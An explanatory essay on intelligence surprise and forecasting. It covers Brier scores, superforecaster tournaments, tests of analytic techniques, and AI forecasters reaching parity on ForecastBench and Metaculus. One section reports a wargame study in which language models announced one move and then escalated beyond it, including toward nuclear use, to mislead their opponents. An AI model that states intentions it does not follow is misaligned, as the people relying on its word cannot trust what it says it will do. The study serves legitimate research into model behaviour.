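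The amateurs had correctly reported what they saw. The mistake was to assume that the visible bombers were the whole operation and that any attack was therefore at least a day or so away. The Air Force had 19 B-2s and normally kept them in hangars, so nobody could tell from public sources where the rest were. An analyst could also have asked why stealth bombers were so easy to follow, though a government trying to frighten Iran into concessions might also have let people see them. It is unclear how much the decoy helped, because Israel had already destroyed much of Iran's air defense and no Iranian records show whether anyone there relied on the flight reports.

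### Drones in ordinary traffic

Three weeks earlier, Ukraine had surprised Russia, one of the most closely watched countries in the world. The Ukrainian security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on trucks. Drivers who apparently did not know what they were carrying parked near several air bases. On June 1 the cabin roofs opened by remote control, and the drones attacked bombers at four bases, one of them in Siberia more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The Ukrainians said they had been preparing for about 18 months.

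Satellite pictures showed the Russian invasion force clearly because nothing else looks like 100,000 soldiers with their tanks and field hospitals. The Ukrainian operation needed only a few trucks, which looked like any others from outside. If five of a million trucks on Russian roads carried drones, inspectors would struggle to single them out. Even if they could check every truck, detect 99 percent of hidden drones and wrongly flag only one truck in 1,000, they would stop about 1,000 trucks without drones along with the five that had them. Better analysis of satellite pictures would not have helped, because the pictures contained almost no evidence of the plot. An informant or a suspicious driver might have exposed it.

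Open sources were more useful after the attack. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. Within days, commercial satellite images showed about a dozen destroyed or badly damaged, though lighter damage might not have been visible from above.

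## Forecasting experiments with human and AI analysts

No one can test whether a better analyst in Moscow would have foreseen the Ukrainian drone attack, but forecasting tournaments come close to such a test for other events. American intelligence agencies have paid for these tournaments since 2011, and AI systems now compete in similar ones.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time. She discriminates well if she gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The Brier score reflects both and is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The earlier example about Assad used the same squared penalty to reward honesty.

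Suppose 20 of 100 border crises end in an attack, and three analysts forecast every crisis.

| Analyst | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20% for every crisis | 0.16 |
| Discerning | 60% for 20 crises, 12 of which end in an attack; 10% for the other 80, 8 of which do | 0.12 |
| Overconfident | 100% for the same 20 crises; 0% for the other 80 | 0.16 |

The cautious analyst is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell dangerous crises from harmless ones. The overconfident analyst picks out the same 20 crises as the discerning analyst, but loses the whole benefit by claiming to be certain.

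### What made volunteers more accurate

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which university teams forecast several hundred events, such as whether a president would leave office by a given date. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to work in different ways. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues reported that training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together each improved both calibration and discrimination.

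The training took less than an hour and taught volunteers to start from base rates and average estimates reached in different ways. It improved their Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent in each of four years. In the first year, forecasters in teams did about 23 percent better than those working alone, according to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner.

The organizers also put the top 2 percent of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into their own teams. According to the book, they became about 50 percent more accurate the next year. Talent alone cannot explain that improvement, since they also had better teammates and probably more motivation. But about 70 percent of superforecasters stayed in the top group from one year to the next, far more than would have done so by luck. They were more accurate when forecasting 300 days ahead than ordinary volunteers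 were at 100 days. A government warned of an attack that much earlier would have much more time to prepare.

Combining forecasts helped further. The project gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then pushed the average closer to 0 or 100 percent. Suppose three people start from even odds, see different evidence and each arrive at 70 percent. Each person's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so the combined odds should be (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is 93 percent. If they all saw the same evidence, the combined forecast should stay at 70 percent. Pushing the average outward therefore assumes that the sources are at least partly independent. German analysts who had applied this method to the reports of Garbo, Brutus and Tate would only have become more confident in a false story.

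The project's combined forecasts beat those of an official comparison group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. News reports said that superforecasters were about 30 percent more accurate than intelligence officers with access to secret information. That comparison was partly unfair, because it compared the project's best method of combining forecasts with prices in a small prediction market for intelligence officers. The volunteers' own prediction market did about as well as the officers' market, so secret information gave the officers no obvious advantage on these questions. However, the organizers needed questions they could publish, and probably avoided those on which secrets mattered most.

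### Testing professional analysts and their methods

Professional analysts' forecasts are rarely scored, because analysts usually write "likely" or "possible" instead of a number. But Alan Barnes, the director of a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa, had his analysts attach numerical probabilities to their forecasts. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 of these. The forecasts accounted for about three quarters of the variation in outcomes, compared with one quarter for the discerning analyst in the table. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder and more important questions.

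This is much better than the case histories suggest, but the analysts chose what to predict. Many of their forecasts may have been easy, such as that a secure ruler would stay in power for another six months. The result shows that analysts can assign sensible probabilities to their routine judgments. It is weak evidence about surprise attacks, because such a collection contains very few of them.

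Agencies often try to improve analysis with structured techniques. The best known is Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which the analyst makes a table of hypotheses and evidence, marks where they conflict, and favors the hypothesis with the fewest conflicts. Heuer designed it to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their preferred answer.

Tests of the technique have been disappointing. In a 2008 experiment by Lehner and colleagues, it reduced this bias only among people with no professional experience of analysis. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 intelligence analysts, some newly trained in the technique, a problem with a known correct probability. Those who used it were slightly less accurate than those who used no particular method. Dhami and colleagues found that the trained analysts had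 skipped some of its steps, so the experiment tested the technique as people use it in practice.

The technique's simple marks can also lead analysts to overlook useful evidence. In the earlier example, troops moved to the border before 60 percent of attacks and in 28 percent of peacetime periods. An analyst who marks that movement as consistent with both explanations may ignore it, even though it roughly doubles the odds of an attack.

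A statistical correction did much better. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent. The analysts learned nothing new, so the evidence they already had must have supported a much better answer than most of them gave.

### Less noise, less bias or more information

A lower Brier score shows that a forecaster did better, but not why. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) used data from the IARPA tournament to develop the BIN model, which separates the three components in its title. In the model, bias means giving probabilities that are consistently too high or consistently too low. Noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, as when someone answers the same question differently later the same day. Information is variation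 that is related to the outcome.

Suppose the evidence supports a 20 percent chance of an attack, but an analyst says 10 percent or 30 percent depending on her mood. This adds 0.1² = 0.01 to her expected Brier score. Averaging the forecasts of four such analysts whose moods are unrelated reduces the extra error to 0.0025 without improving any individual analyst's judgment.

As a rule of thumb, the researchers attributed about half of the improvement from training, teamwork and selection to less noise, and about a quarter each to less bias and more information. These shares depend on the model's statistical assumptions, since nobody can observe noise directly. If they are roughly right, ordinary forecasters lose a good deal of accuracy through inconsistency, and a better analyst could avoid that loss without new information. But once an analyst has removed all the noise and bias, any further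 improvement must come from information.

### AI forecasters catch up

Software can reduce noise cheaply by running several models on the same question and combining their answers. The best system on ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, works partly this way. The system, developed by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

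In October 2025 superforecasters led the best model by 0.017 Brier points, about a year's progress at the rate AI was improving. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, but it apparently did so by July of that year. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the Cassi system and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the one observed about 41 percent of the time. For the other entries the figure was 14 to 16 percent, which is weaker support for equality, since a test can miss a real difference.

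Metaculus, a forecasting website, pits professional forecasters against bots on new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding weaker bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 finished about 12 points behind the professionals.

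Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time. One win could be partly luck, but AI systems also held five of the top ten places near the end of the contest, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best people on political questions. He has since changed his mind, though he works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

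### Old human scores and borrowed prices

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the IARPA project and sells superforecasters' services, disputes the ForecastBench result. In *Not So Fast*, the company objects that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The superforecasters did not answer the same questions as the newest models, so the institute that runs ForecastBench has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

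This objection is fair, although ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, which gives them some of the benefit of teamwork. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests, where people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Good Judgment cited those contests as evidence that professionals lead "by a large margin", but that was no longer true in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026, but apparently had not published results by early December.

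Another objection is that half of ForecastBench's questions, those from prediction markets and similar sites, include a recent market price or crowd forecast that the forecasters could see. Good Judgment notes that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so the model was doing little more than copying them.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) worked out how much the prices matter. On the benchmark's scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always forecasts 50 percent scores 50.

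| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying the market price. Superforecasters also had the prices, so comparing them with Cassi's system is fair in that respect. Both seem to have improved somewhat on the market price, but Dominus tested 527 entries and found none whose advantage over the market remained after a strict correction for luck.

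The prices matter even more for intelligence work, because a market price sums up what many people have already inferred, and no such price exists for a secret that only a few officials are considering. The baseline models' score of 51.5 suggests that simple models do badly without one. The best systems can search for evidence themselves, but nobody has published how well they do without seeing other forecasters' views.

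### Forecasting a war as it unfolded

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, after the training data of the language models then available ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) used the attack to test five of these models. Li, Li and Zhou picked 11 moments between February 27 and March 6, gave the models news articles published before each one, and asked 42 questions about what would happen next.

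On average, the models gave a probability of 72 percent to the outcome that occurred. They did better on the economic effects of the war (79 percent) than on escalation or political signals (67 percent each). For example, they gave an average probability of 82 percent that Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. Iran had not done so by mid-March, when the researchers wrote up their results. The averages are a crude measure because this way of scoring rewards false certainty, as in the Assad example.

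The most useful test for warning came on February 27, the day before the attack. All five models gave American strikes a probability of 75 to 90 percent. Their answers diverged when they were asked separately whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave this 36 percent, arguing that the huge military build-up had created its own momentum. Gemini 3.1 Flash gave it 65 percent, partly because of reports of progress in talks, although it had also put the chance of strikes at 75 percent. The questions were vague enough to allow some overlap, but Gemini's two answers are hard to reconcile. An analyst could have noticed this by comparing them, without any new evidence.

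The researchers wrote their questions after the war had begun, so they knew which subjects had turned out to matter. Later news also seems to have leaked into the material, perhaps because websites updated their articles after publishing them. Claude's answer for February 28 on whether Iran would retaliate mentions Iranian strikes that had already happened and the appointment of a new supreme leader, which Li and colleagues date to March 3. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well models could have predicted the war, but it shows that several models can read the same reports and disagree about a government's intentions, as the allies did about Russia in 2022.

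### Models that deceive one another

None of the experiments so far included an opponent who was trying to mislead the forecaster. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each model predicted its opponent's move, announced its own intended move and then chose its actual move, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The moves ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne scored at 1,000 points.

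GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. At the middle levels, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, it went further than it had announced in 70 percent of cases. Its opponents had a record of its past moves but did not adapt. Claude's behavior resembled that of the enemy in Sobel's model, except that a better analyst could have found the pattern in the record.

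The models often predicted one another fairly well. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Against other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one, often by escalating sharply when it was about to lose. Opponents that had learned to expect restraint did not expect this. In one game, Gemini observed that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted another empty threat just before GPT-5.2 launched a strike.

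A better analyst could have asked how a deadline would change a losing player's incentives, but other errors were unavoidable. The software occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one and told only that player, so the opponent could not tell from the move itself whether it was deliberate. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks were accidents of this kind. It had chosen a smaller nuclear campaign in one case and a final warning in the other.

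Twenty-one games are too few to measure the models' skill precisely, and newer models may play differently. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. No people played the same games, so the results don't show whether a human analyst would have seen through Claude or GPT-5.2 sooner.

### Brenner's case against an AI oracle

Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) that AI will not end intelligence surprises. He says AI systems will lack the data they need on well-guarded countries such as North Korea, and rivals will feed them false data, which AI makes easier to produce. He adds that systems trained on the past will predict that the future resembles it, as CIA analysts did when they judged that sending missiles to Cuba would be out of character for Moscow. Even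 with perfect data, he says, the future would still be undetermined, and governments, unlike the weather, react to one another's moves.

Brenner's point about missing data is his strongest, and it agrees with the mathematical limits described earlier. But it applies to every analyst and does not show how much more an AI system could get from the data agencies already have. The Cuba example has the same weakness, because the analysts who relied too heavily on the past were human. Brenner also says political events cannot be given meaningful probabilities. The Canadian forecasts and the tournaments are good evidence against this, since events that skilled forecasters call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time.

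Recent results give some support to his worry about relying on the past. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year at 5 percent, and it then solved one. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists this among several cases in which forecasters underestimated AI progress. One unlikely event proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that methods based on past rates work badly when the rate is changing.

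The reactions of other governments are also hard to predict. Leaders often need to know what a rival will do if they mobilize, which requires a conditional forecast. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

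### Hidden answers, rare attacks and an unknown ceiling

Most tournament questions have no opponent hiding the answer, and they need an answer that everyone can check within weeks or months. Intelligence agencies typically face questions such as whether a country has a secret weapons programme, but a tournament would probably leave that one out because it may stay unresolved for decades.

Average scores also hide skill at predicting rare attacks. Suppose one attack occurs in 1,000 weeks. A forecaster who always gives a probability of 0.1 percent has a Brier score of about 0.0010. A far better forecaster gives 30 percent in the week of the attack and in two quiet weeks, and 0.1 percent otherwise, for a score of about 0.0007. The second forecaster's warning is very valuable, yet the difference between their scores is only about a fiftieth of the gap between superforecasters and the best model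 in October 2025. Half the market questions on ForecastBench had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent, and very few concern surprise attacks, so a system could score very well on the benchmark and still be poor at warning of such attacks.

Matching the best human forecasters does not show how much better an analyst could be. On the 57 market questions settled since 2024, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083. If even the best possible use of the evidence left each answer with about a 9 percent chance of being wrong, the lowest achievable score would average 0.09 × 0.91, or about 0.082, and superforecasters had almost no room to improve. If that chance was only 2 percent, the lowest score would average about 0.02, and they could have avoided about three quarters of their error. Each question has only one outcome, so the scores cannot show which case is true.

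If AI systems keep improving well past the superforecasters, people must have been far from the ceiling on forecasting accuracy. If progress stops near the human level, the ceiling may be close, or people and machines may share a weakness. Games allow a more direct test. Alexander reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game that they can replay many times from the same position, so they can measure how often each outcome follows and compare a forecast with the true probability. They could also change a single decision to see its effect. If they let some players hide their armies or spread false reports, they could measure how much concealment reduces even the best forecaster's accuracy.
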